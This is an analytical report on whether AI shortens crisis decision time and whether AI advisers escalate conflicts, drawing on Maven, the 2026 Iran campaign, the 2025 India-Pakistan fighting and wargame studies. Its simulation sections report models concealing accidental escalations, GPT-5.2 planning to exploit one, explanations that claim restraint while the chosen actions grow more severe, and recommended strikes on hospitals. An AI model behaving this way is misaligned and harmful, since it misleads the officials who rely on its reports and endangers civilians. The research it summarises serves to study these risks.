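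## Do AI systems leave leaders less time in a crisis?

Better software can get a satellite image to a missile crew sooner, while the target is still there, but this doesn't necessarily give governments less time to decide whether to go to war. Debates about AI and the speed of war often confuse targeting time with political decision time. Targeting time runs from the moment a sensor detects an object to the moment somebody fires at it. Political decision time runs from the first warning to the government's choice of a response, which may be to do nothing.

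The evidence on targeting comes from exercises, official statements during the war with Iran and a study of how the US military plans air strikes. The evidence on political decisions consists mainly of theoretical arguments and historical cases. No one seems to have published measurements of how long governments deliberate with and without AI.

### Where the hours go

In a hypothetical crisis, a drone of unknown origin hits a border post, and a neighbour's missile launchers leave their garrison the same night. The government has an ally that might fight alongside it and gets its drones from a foreign supplier. The government's response involves seven steps. The hours in the table are invented.

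| Step | What people have to do | What software can speed up | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notice the launchers in the sensor data | Most of it | 2 |
| Fuse | Combine images, radar and intercepted messages | Most of it | 3 |
| Nominate targets | List what to hit, and with which weapon | Much of it, apart from checking | 5 |
| Interpret intent | Judge whether the neighbour is attacking, threatening or taking precautions | Searching and summarising, but not the judgement | 5 |
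| Consult | Ask the ally what it will support and the supplier what it will permit | Translating and sharing documents, but not agreeing | 5 |
| Attribute | Establish who sent the drone | Some analysis of wreckage and signals | 2 |
| Decide | Choose a response and accept responsibility for it | Very little | 2 |

The steps add up to 24 hours, of which 10 can be automated. If software did those 10 hours of work a hundred times faster, in 6 minutes, the whole process would still take 14.1 hours, making it only 1.7 times as fast as before. Even software that took no time at all could not bring it below 14 hours. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, which says that the steps that haven't been sped up limit how much faster the whole process can get.

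Leaders lose much more time only if they also shorten the slow steps. If they halve interpretation and consultation, from 10 hours to 5, the total falls to 9.1 hours. If they allow one hour for the two combined, it falls to 5.1. The example assumes that each step waits for the one before, but real staffs work on several at once. It also allows only two hours for attribution, which can take days or weeks.

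### What Maven has sped up

The best-documented system for the first three steps is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, built mainly by the American company Palantir. It puts data from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals on one map, and image-recognition models draw boxes around possible targets. When an officer selects a target, the software compares the aircraft or missiles that could hit it by distance, fuel and time to strike. The officer can then order the strike from the same screen, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* A Pentagon official said that this work used to involve eight or nine systems, and people moved information between them by hand. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the programme, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

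The most frequently quoted figure about Maven comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps practised finding targets, getting approval and firing, first in simulations and later with live rounds. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. That is far fewer people, but it doesn't show that the smaller cell was faster. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors involved in the project and watched one exercise, which is good evidence of how the Army used the system but not a controlled trial.

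Army leaders also hope firing units will make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to leave a target alone. Probasco describes this rate as a goal, not a result. It would mean one decision every 3.6 seconds, so if a cell of 20 people did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention.

The US military's planning cycle for air strikes is closer to the invented example. It takes 72 hours, a timetable that dates from the Vietnam War. Commanders set objectives, and their staff choose targets, match weapons to them, assign aircraft, crews and refuelling tankers, and write the orders. In 2003 the cycle repeatedly frustrated General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion of Iraq, because a target that suddenly became important might have to wait three or four days. A faster process handles unexpected targets, but only a few, because commanders keep few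 aircraft on call.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, argue that decision-support systems could speed up steps that now take 60 of the 72 hours. They exclude the first 12 hours, when commanders work out what the strikes are supposed to achieve. Assigning aircraft now takes 12 to 18 hours. Software like that used by parcel companies could produce a schedule in minutes, but officers would still have to review it and try alternatives, so the step might still take a few hours. They also think that matching weapons to targets will continue to need experienced people. Nobody has built such a system yet, and the main obstacle is that much of the data sits in the spreadsheets and slides of individual units.

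### The tempo of Operation Epic Fury

The American air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day, according to military statements collected by Defense One (2026). The *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), which US Central Command (CENTCOM) updated during the war, lists about 6,000 targets struck after 13 days. CENTCOM's count passed 11,000 by 28 March and 13,000 by 6 April.

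Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said on 11 March that AI tools could turn work that had taken "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". He added that humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot and when. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran during Operation Epic Fury* (2026) notes that Cooper didn't name any system, but that press reports said the military was using Maven and Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. CSIS calls the first day's count a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but gives no source for the comparison.

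The strike counts don't show how much AI contributed. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the campaign followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against this set of targets, according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. A military can carry out a thousand strikes in a day from a list its officers prepared over years, even if the software that helped compile the list was slow. The fact sheet of 6 April lists three types of heavy bomber, five types of fighter and two types of nuclear-powered vessel, among much else, but doesn't mention AI.

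The pace also fell. After the first day's 1,000 or more targets, the official totals imply about 420 a day until the thirteenth day, about 310 a day until 28 March and about 220 a day until 6 April. The attackers were probably working through a prepared list and had fewer targets left, since nothing suggests that the software got worse. They still had many left on 11 March, though, when President Trump said there was "practically nothing left to target", and US forces hit more than 7,000 others after that.

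The campaign is also poor evidence about how much time political leaders have to decide. Trump gave the order about nine and a half hours before the first strikes, at a moment that suited Washington. He wasn't reacting to a warning that might be false. Iran's leaders had very little time, but mainly because aircraft and missiles were already on their way.

### Why leaders might cut the slow steps

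A government might deliberate for less time because it fears a faster opponent. Lin-Greenberg (2020), in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a rival's use of AI could make its military actions faster and more frequent, and force allied commanders to respond more quickly. In the invented crisis, ministers who believe the neighbour can plan a strike in an hour may feel that they can't spend five hours working out its intentions, even if the neighbour's software doesn't work.

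A country's own software can create similar pressure by revealing a brief opportunity to attack. Lin-Greenberg gives the example of a system that shows allied leaders a rival's mobile missile launchers or submarines preparing to leave their bases. These forces will be much harder to find once they disperse, so the leaders have little time to discuss what to do. Without the system, they might have learned of the departure too late to attack, and could have debated for longer because there was less to decide.

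Governments can also give up time in advance through pre-planned responses. Ministers might authorise air-defence crews to fire at any drone from a certain direction, or agree with an ally that a particular warning will lead to a particular deployment. This lets them think calmly, but they have to decide what the warning means before it arrives, when they can only imagine the circumstances. Germany's war plan in 1914 relied on railway timetables and a quick victory over France, which left its leaders little room to wait once Russia had mobilised. Software that recognises the agreed warning within seconds would speed up a pre-planned response and leave less time for anyone to notice that the circumstances were different from those ministers had imagined.

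Leaders may also lose time without deciding to. Automation bias may lead officers to skip checks, and commanders who get data instantly may expect judgements just as quickly. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list both as risks of decision-support systems, along with pressure to assign fewer people to a decision, but they do not measure how often either happens.

### Allies who have to agree

Consultation is probably the hardest step to speed up, because it involves governments with different interests. NATO's members clashed over Suez in 1956 and Iraq in 2003, and processing the intelligence faster would not have prevented either dispute. Lin-Greenberg thinks AI makes such disagreements more dangerous by shortening the time available for compromise.

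He adds that allies may differ in how much they trust the same AI system. In a 2018 survey, 13 per cent of respondents in Japan and 17 per cent in South Korea said that they trusted AI, compared with 25 per cent in the United States and 43 per cent in Turkey. The respondents were members of the public rather than ministers or generals, and the survey predates today's systems. The problem is still realistic, because one government may want to act on a warning that its ally considers unproven, and neither can question a neural network about its reasoning as it could question an analyst. Allies may also disagree about how to treat an opponent who blames an attack on a faulty algorithm. The opponent could also circulate fabricated recordings of allied leaders to make them doubt one another.

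Lin-Greenberg's argument is theoretical and draws on research into alliances and on how AI works. Slow consultation isn't always a safeguard because, as he points out, it can leave an alliance unable to respond to a real threat, and a government that expects this may be more tempted to act alone.

A recipient of supplied weapons may be able to strike without consulting its supplier. Allies who fight together need each other's bases, aircraft and consent, but a recipient with a stock of drones and its own targeting software needs none of these for its next strike. If the strike surprises the supplier, it has to find out what happened and answer the adversary's accusations in the same few hours, and software could speed up the strike without speeding up that work.

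### Warnings and what they mean

In May 2024, shortly after Taiwan's new president took office, China held large air and naval exercises around the island. Sensors could show where the ships and aircraft were, but not whether Beijing was sending a political message, applying pressure or preparing for war. Dennis Phua uses this episode to distinguish warning from interpretation in *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. AI can detect unusual activity and suggest responses within seconds, but leaders still have to weigh competing explanations and judge how their own actions will look to others.

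Phua's argument depends on governments needing less confidence to take a precaution than to reach a conclusion. Putting air defences on alert may seem sensible even if there is only a one-in-ten chance that an attack is coming. But the other side can see the alert and may interpret it as preparation for an attack. When it responds with its own precautions, the first government has new evidence that something is wrong. Each side has behaved reasonably, but both are now reacting partly to the effects of their own decisions.

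An earlier warning could leave leaders with less time to think. Suppose new software detects a neighbour's launchers six hours sooner than the old system would have. If the government used those hours only to gather information, it would have six more hours to think. But if it moves its own launchers within the first hour and the neighbour responds two hours later, it faces a more dangerous situation three hours before the old system would have alerted it.

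Phua proposes that leaders ask four things before acting on an AI system's warning: whether others will see the response, whether leaders could reverse it, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it closes off options before they understand what is happening. By this standard, leaders could safely ask analysts for a second opinion but not announce an alliance deployment on television.

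The historical examples support the value of having time. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a false alarm. In 1995 Russian leaders had to decide whether a Norwegian research rocket was a threat. In both cases people had little time, but enough to doubt the warning. Phua says these events don't show that AI will cause similar crises, and he doesn't want to slow down warning systems, since in some crises delay is the greater danger. His commentary is an argument about how crises develop and doesn't measure how governments have used such systems.

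### From conventional AI to nuclear weapons

*Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), by Chernavskikh and Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes two ways in which AI outside nuclear forces could make nuclear war more likely. Like Phua's work, the paper is conceptual, but it explains why losing hours in a crisis would matter more for some countries than for others.

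Decision-support systems may misidentify a threat or present accurate information in a way that encourages an aggressive conclusion, and officers may not have time to check the output. A leader deciding whether to use nuclear weapons also has to judge an opponent's intentions, which AI predicts much less well than a missile's path. The danger is greatest if the country keeps missiles ready to launch within minutes, as Russia and the United States do, because its leader might act on a mistaken warning before anyone finds the error. China and India normally store their warheads separately from their launchers, so they would need longer to use them. Requiring several people to approve a launch would also provide some protection.

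The other pathway involves conventional weapons that can find and destroy nuclear forces, which strategists call a counterforce capability. A nuclear-armed state deters attack partly because enough of its weapons would survive to retaliate. If an opponent's drones and sensors became better at finding its mobile launchers, the state might fear losing them and feel pressure to use them first, even if the opponent had not planned to attack them. Conventional and nuclear forces often share bases, radars and communications, so a strike meant to weaken a country's air force could look like the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces.

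AI may put smaller nuclear arsenals, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, at greater risk than others. Finding and destroying submarines, missile silos and several air bases at once would still require enormous forces, and SIPRI expects the retaliatory forces of technologically advanced nuclear states to remain survivable in the near term.

This pathway is relevant to supply because it doesn't require a great power to fire the weapon. Chernavskikh and Palayer write that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to strike Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia has a large and varied arsenal, so its restraint may be a poor guide to how other countries would react. The same attacks might have worried the leaders of a country with a few dozen launchers much more.

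### How faster analysis can buy time

All these arguments assume that leaders lose the time that software saves. They could keep it instead. The difference depends on whether the crisis has a fixed deadline, and a little more arithmetic makes this clear:

time for human judgement = time until leaders must act − time for analysis

Suppose that the neighbour's launchers will be ready to fire 24 hours after leaving their garrison. If staff need 10 hours to detect, combine and list everything, 14 hours remain for interpretation, consultation, attribution and the decision. If software does the staff work in 6 minutes, 23.9 hours remain. The whole process would take 14.1 hours if the later steps still took 14, but ministers can use the almost ten hours saved to think.

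The ministers are worse off than before only if the deadline falls below 14.1 hours. Suppose the neighbour has bought similar software and can now be ready in 8 hours. The ministers then have 7.9 hours to decide, a little over half of what they had originally. Without their own software, they would have to decide before their staff had finished the analysis. Each government therefore has a good reason to adopt the faster system, even though both had more time when neither had it. The same problem is familiar from arms races, and it explains how faster analysis can give leaders more time even though AI shortens crises.

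Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco make a similar point about planning ammunition deliveries. If software produces a plan in minutes, officers can respond sooner or spend longer reviewing the plan and considering alternatives. For a parliamentary inquiry after a crisis, the useful evidence would be a log of when the warning arrived, when ministers first discussed it, and when they consulted the ally and the supplier. Strike counts can't show how governments used their time, and neither can experiments that give language models a deadline, since those test how the models choose.

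### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is a useful test case because both countries have nuclear weapons, used imported drones and had powerful foreign partners. Most public information about it comes from the two governments, which contradict each other about their losses, some of the attacks and how the fighting ended.

On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed militants backed by Pakistan, and Pakistan denied any involvement. India took 15 days to respond with force, during which it suspended a treaty on sharing river water, briefed foreign governments and prepared its strikes. Shortly after 1 a.m. on 7 May its forces hit nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir that it described as militant camps. India called the operation measured and said it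 had avoided military facilities. Pakistan said the strikes had killed civilians and its pilots had shot down five Indian aircraft. India later acknowledged losing some aircraft, without saying how many.

Over the next two days the fighting spread to military targets, and drones became much more prominent. On 8 May Pakistan said it had brought down 25 Harops, Israeli-made drones that circle over an area before diving at a target. India said it had attacked Pakistani air-defence radars after Pakistan tried to hit Indian bases. It then accused Pakistan of sending 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places during the following night, perhaps to test Indian air defences, and said early examination of the wreckage suggested they were Songars, a Turkish model. Pakistan denied India's accusations at the time. Early on 10 May India fired missiles at several Pakistani air bases, and Pakistan launched missiles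 and drones at Indian ones.

The countries that armed India and Pakistan were on opposing sides of larger rivalries. India flew French Rafale fighters and used some Russian air-defence missiles, while Pakistan flew Chinese J-10C fighters and gets most of its imported weapons from China. India's deputy army chief said in July that China had also given Pakistan live information about Indian deployments. Pakistan's army chief rejected the claim of outside help. If the Indian account is correct, China provided targeting data during a war between two nuclear-armed states without joining the fighting, much as Russia reportedly did for Iran a year later.

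AI's known role was small. India's government praised Akashteer, an automated network that combines radar data so that air-defence crews see the same picture, and an Indian general later said that the army had used AI software to combine intelligence and assess threats. These official claims concern detecting threats and combining data, and they don't show how much time the software saved. Neither side has shown that a drone chose its own target. An operator can use the Harop's camera to select a target or break off an attack, and a drone that flies to stored coordinates or follows a pilot's commands doesn't need AI. The clearest public example of AI use was a fabricated video in which a Pakistani military spokesman seemed to admit the loss of two aircraft. Some Indian media outlets repeated it, but there is no good evidence that it influenced either government's decisions.

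India spent 15 days on its first decision, and the exchanges that followed lasted about 88 hours, so the timing doesn't suggest that software rushed the leaders either. Leaders were under great pressure, but public anger, reports of lost aircraft and the short distance between the two countries' bases can explain it without AI. The most worrying moment for nuclear escalation also involved ordinary missiles. One of the bases India hit on 10 May was Nur Khan, near the headquarters of Pakistan's army and of the organisation that looks after its nuclear arsenal. SIPRI worries about this kind of overlap between conventional and nuclear targets. Pakistan's military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then said that no meeting had taken place.

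The American government had time to change its mind. On 8 May the vice-president, JD Vance, said that the conflict was basically not America's business. By 10 May he and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had phoned leaders in both countries. At 3.35 that afternoon, Indian time, Pakistan's director general of military operations called his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop firing at 5 o'clock. Trump announced the ceasefire and took credit for it. Pakistan thanked him, but India insisted that the two armies had settled it between themselves.

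The officers had allowed 85 minutes for their orders to reach the units. That was manageable because pilots, missile crews and drone operators could still receive an instruction. A drone that had lost its radio link, as many have over Ukraine, would have carried on with its attack. Each side accused the other of violations within hours, but the fighting died down overnight and the two officers spoke again on 12 May.

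## Do AI advisers and uncrewed weapons make leaders more likely to escalate?

Leaders in a real crisis face public anger, casualties, rumours and worried allies all at once, so researchers can't use a case like the fighting between India and Pakistan to isolate the effect of drones or AI advice. An experiment can isolate it by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same. In some experiments, language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text) act as the leaders of countries. In others, people play the leaders and the organisers change the weapon involved. Almost all the evidence below therefore comes from simulations with no lives at stake.

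### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Rivera et al. (2024) and Lamparth et al. (2024) started the current research on language models as decision-makers in a conflict. The most detailed experiment since then is in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games, with six between each pair of models and one between each model and a copy of itself. One player led a country with better technology and more nuclear warheads. The other led a country with a much larger army and had a reputation for taking risks.

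The games lasted 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model first had to assess the situation in writing and predict what its opponent would do. It then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both players moved at the same time, so neither could react to the other's move that turn. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. The models saw a description of each action but not the number Payne used to rank it.

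Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a player chose a nuclear action, even just announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, the software had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only that player learned that the change was accidental.

The scoring rule matters for interpreting the results because it gave territory after each turn to the player who had taken the more forceful action, with a larger gain when the gap between the two actions was larger. A player who gained enough territory won immediately. The rules counted all-out nuclear war as mutual destruction only if both players launched on the same turn, so a player who launched alone could win by destroying the other side's cities.

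### The two meanings of 95 per cent

The paper's best-known figure is 95 per cent, but accounts differ on what it measures. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to threats in the headline, but quotes Payne saying that 95 per cent of games saw tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller nuclear weapons on military targets. The paper reports both figures. At least one side signalled that it might use nuclear weapons in all 21 games, and both sides did so in 20 of them (95 per cent). Payne also reports that 20 games (95 per cent) crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use. The exception must be the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, because neither side went beyond signalling in its 40 turns.

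The figure for nuclear use may be a little too high. Payne counts every action ranked at 450 or above as use, but two actions in that range are only threats: a threat to attack cities and a final warning. He reports that players made such threats three times when no one had used a nuclear weapon. If these were three separate games in which no one used one later, the true figure would be 17 of 21 games, or 81 per cent. Some of the strikes may also have been accidents, because an accident could move a threat up one step and make it a strike.

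All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident pushed a less extreme action to the top of the scale. Claude never reached it, although it often threatened to attack cities.

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and the models chose none of them in about 650 decisions. The mildest action they chose was returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times. Payne finds the lack of concessions alarming and suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in. The scoring rule offers a simpler explanation, at least in part, because a player who made a concession while the other attacked would lose territory. The game also had no voters, soldiers' families or ruined cities to give players a reason to make peace.

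### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the player with more territory won. The win counts in the table exclude games in which a model played against itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Crossed the threshold for nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
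| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 79% |

The reversal came mainly from GPT-5.2. Without a deadline it held back even when it was losing, and it crossed the threshold for nuclear use in only 17 per cent of its games, but with a deadline it crossed the threshold every time. In one game with a deadline, whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get all the mineral deposits the players were competing for. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", ordered a limited nuclear strike and won.

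Claude's results got worse because it expected GPT-5.2 to remain as restrained as it had been earlier. In a game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to outright victory on turn 11. It wrote that GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a recent nuclear threat suggested that "their resolve may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and so gained enough territory to win.

Payne thinks GPT-5.2's restraint comes from training in which people rate a model's answers and the developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters like. In his view, this training made the model reluctant to escalate, but the prospect of certain defeat could outweigh that reluctance. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

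Payne points out that the games with deadlines also had different stories. Some of these encouraged the use of nuclear weapons. One told the players that the side that struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Another said that they had to consider all options because defeat would destroy their country's political system. The effect of the deadline therefore can't be separated from the effect of the story. The scoring rule also meant that a losing player on the last turn had nothing to gain from restraint, so a person who only wanted to win might have done the same as GPT-5.2.

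Whatever the explanation, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have concluded it was cautious. A recipient that is losing a war is more likely than its supplier to ask for advice under a deadline, for example when a ceasefire will freeze the front line at midnight. A supplier that tests its software in calmer conditions could miss how it will behave for the recipient.

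### How opponents interpreted accidents

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns. The software notified the affected player and prompted it to consider informing the other side, but no model ever described an escalation as unintended. Some planned to take advantage of the accident. After one, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably, and that this could be useful.

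The opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. When an accident made one of Claude's moves more escalatory, GPT-5.2 described Claude as having "a consistent escalation bias" and unreliable signals. Gemini drew a similar conclusion after another of Claude's accidents. Psychologists call this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. Payne notes that historians and political scientists have found that people make the same mistake in real crises.

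A player in these games knew about its own accidents, but a supplier may not know about a recipient's. If a recipient's drone hits a ship by mistake, the recipient has the flight records and may prefer to say nothing if the attack has made it look stronger. The supplier then can't honestly tell the adversary that the attack was an accident. Payne's games had only two players, so they can't show how an adversary would react to a denial from a government that hadn't fired the weapon.

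### Asking for one decision at a time

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on single decisions rather than a long game with a winner. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of which were about escalation. In these 76, the model had to recommend one of five options to a nuclear-armed state: avoid escalation, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. The researchers varied which state the model was advising and sometimes added sentences to increase the pressure. They asked every question five times with the options in random order and collected about 380,000 answers.

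The models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of their answers about escalation. Threats were much more common, at between 8 and 22 per cent depending on the model. At first this seems to contradict Payne, especially since both studies tested GPT-5.2. Part of the difference comes from what they count. Payne reports whether nuclear use happened at any point in a game, and a game gives the players many chances. An average game had about 31 decisions by the two players combined. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be:

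1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47

So a model that recommends nuclear use once in 50 answers could still produce it in nearly half of all games.

This doesn't explain the whole difference. Payne counts 28 actions above the threshold after which the opponent still had a turn to respond. There were 21 games with two players each, so the final turns could have added at most 42 more. That puts between 4 and 11 per cent of all decisions above the threshold, still more than Jensen and colleagues found. Payne's scoring rule is a likely reason, because the benchmark gave no reward for escalating.

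The effects of the sentences added to increase the pressure support this explanation. These sentences described the situation as a danger to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. The version about a strategic strike raised the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use by 4.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and by 8.3 points for DeepSeek, a Chinese model, which was the largest effect. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 went from rarely crossing the nuclear threshold to always crossing it. Alarming words seem to increase escalation much more when the rules also make restraint a sure way to lose.

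The benchmark also found that the models often contradicted themselves. Their five answers to the same question about escalation all agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This is a serious problem for an adviser, because an officer who asks once gets one fluently justified answer and can't tell that the next might have been different. A consistent model isn't necessarily a cautious one. Gemini was the most consistent and also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent.

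A single question leaves out much of what governments do in a crisis. The models couldn't ask for more information, send a private message or consult an ally. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the questions about escalation, the models chose it 19 per cent of the time, usually to combine several of the original options or attach conditions to them.

Leo Keay says in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, that the King's College games offer limited insight into real crises. He got less alarming results by giving his model more material: military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames. He ran hundreds of simulations of American strategy, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear use usually occurred when one side was about to lose the conventional war, and it generally stayed limited. Keay gives no figures,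 so his results are hard to compare with the others, but they also suggest that what researchers put into a simulation strongly affects how far it escalates.

### Comparing models with people

It is hard to judge whether a model escalates too much without knowing what people would do in the same situation. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same games or answer the same questions. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six language models with groups of business students at American universities, who had played governments and other organisations in four exercises. The exercises covered the Arctic, the Middle East, US-China rivalry over Taiwan, and a wildfire. The students received a briefing and picked one economic, one security and one political action from short lists. In three of the exercises, they then discussed the results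 and repeated the process. The models later received the same briefings and lists.

In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time. In the second round, this fell to between 16 and 33 per cent, about the same as the 17 to 33 per cent expected from choosing at random, since each list had three to six actions.

Low agreement doesn't mean the models were more aggressive. Instructors had graded the actions by severity, and both the students and the models chose more severe ones in the second round. Gemini and Claude increased the severity most, ChatGPT changed relatively little, and the students fell in between. The exercises also seem to have had only about one group of students for each role, so nobody knows how often two groups of students would have agreed with each other. Business students may also decide differently from ministers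 or generals.

The models' explanations could mislead people who rely on them. Solopova and colleagues found that the explanations mostly stressed stability, cooperation and reducing risk, even as the models' actions became more severe. In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 described a set of nuclear strikes as "strictly limited to military targets" on the same turn that an accident turned them into all-out nuclear war. To judge whether advice is cautious, an official should look at the recommended action before reading the reasons for it.

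### Buying advice from another country

A recipient that gets its decision-support software from a foreign supplier also gets the tendencies of the language model inside it. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested how much these tendencies differ between models by running 90 simulations of an air war among six invented countries. In each simulation, one model controlled all six countries. Each simulation lasted 14 turns, and on each turn a country could take up to three actions from a list of 30. The list included attacks on places that the laws of war protect, such as hospitals and refugee camps.

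Meta's Llama 3.1 attacked at least one civilian target in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third, and Gemini 2.5 in about a sixth. Llama averaged 3.5 such attacks per simulation, GPT-4o 1.5, and Gemini 0.9. These were a small fraction of the 252 actions that six countries could take in 14 turns, but recommending the bombing of a hospital even once is a very serious error. The attacks also became more harmful as the simulations went on. For strikes on civilian targets and on infrastructure used by both civilians and soldiers, expected civilian deaths averaged 16.5 in the first four turns and 27.7 in the last five.

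Drinkall concludes that choosing a model amounts to choosing a level of legal and moral risk. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the absolute rates. He acknowledges that half of the 30 available actions were attacks, which may have encouraged aggression, and that the death tolls were rough estimates based on a few past incidents. He also had no human players for comparison.

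He found less evidence that the models treated regions differently. He set the same war in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, and the location made no significant difference to how often a model attacked civilian targets. Two models attacked shared infrastructure more often elsewhere than in the South China Sea. Gemini, for example, did so 1.8 times as often in the Middle East. But most regional comparisons showed no clear difference, and he ran only ten simulations for each model in each region.

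The advice depended more clearly on which country was asking. Jensen and colleagues put real states into otherwise identical scenarios, and on average the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Two allies that described the same crisis to the same software could therefore get different advice.

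This may not be bias, because Pakistan's actual strategy includes threatening early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and the models sometimes mentioned such policies. In a smaller sample, for instance, a quarter of the answers advising China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. If a supplier tests a model as an adviser to its own government, it may learn little about the advice the recipient will get.

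Only one of these studies deals directly with helping a partner. Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, described five possible military interventions to GPT-4o mini, a small and now outdated model, and asked it to score each from 0 to 100. He varied seven factors, including the chance of victory and public support, and collected 64,000 answers. Defending a partner from invasion got the highest average score, 43, compared with 35 across all five interventions.

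The wording of the question makes this result weak evidence that language models are particularly willing to fight for allies. All five cases ended by asking whether the model would order an invasion of Country B, but in the case about helping a partner, Country B was the partner. The model may have understood the question as it was meant, but there is no way to tell from the score. Other models also gave very different answers, with average scores ranging from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

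### Whether people would follow the advice

These experiments counted the model's answer as the decision, but in a real government someone would read the recommendation and could reject it. There is no public evidence that any government lets a language model decide whether to go to war. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

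Newer models, which may behave differently, have also replaced the three models Payne tested. The results are better evidence of how much behaviour can vary with the model, the wording and the rules of the game than of how current models would behave.

Bad advice could still cause escalation if people accepted it too readily. To measure automation bias in a crisis, researchers could give two groups of officers the same intelligence and show only one group an AI system's mistaken recommendation to attack. If 20 per cent of officers chose to attack without the recommendation and 35 per cent did with it, the advice would have raised the rate by 15 percentage points. A third group could receive the same recommendation from a human analyst, so that researchers could tell whether officers trusted machines too much or would have followed the advice from either source.

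Such an experiment should also test good recommendations, because officers who reject everything the software proposes would avoid automation bias but lose any benefit from the software. An AI adviser could prevent a war by discouraging an attack based on a false report. None of the language-model studies above can show how often officers would reject all advice or how often an adviser would prevent a war.

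### Losing a drone instead of a crew

The evidence on how people react to uncrewed weapons is more direct. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) gave teams of national security professionals a crisis in which an adversary shot down one of their aircraft. The aircraft was a drone for some teams and had a crew for others. He calls this method comparative wargaming. Ordinary wargames usually run a scenario once, so they can't show how changing one detail would have affected the outcome.

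Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019) reports results from an early draft. All three teams that lost a crew approved strikes on the adversary, and two of them also sent troops into enemy territory to recover the wreckage and the bodies. None of the four teams that lost a drone launched a strike, although they all thought some response was necessary. An American colonel on a team that had lost a crew said "the gloves are off", whereas teams discussing a lost drone were often flippant.

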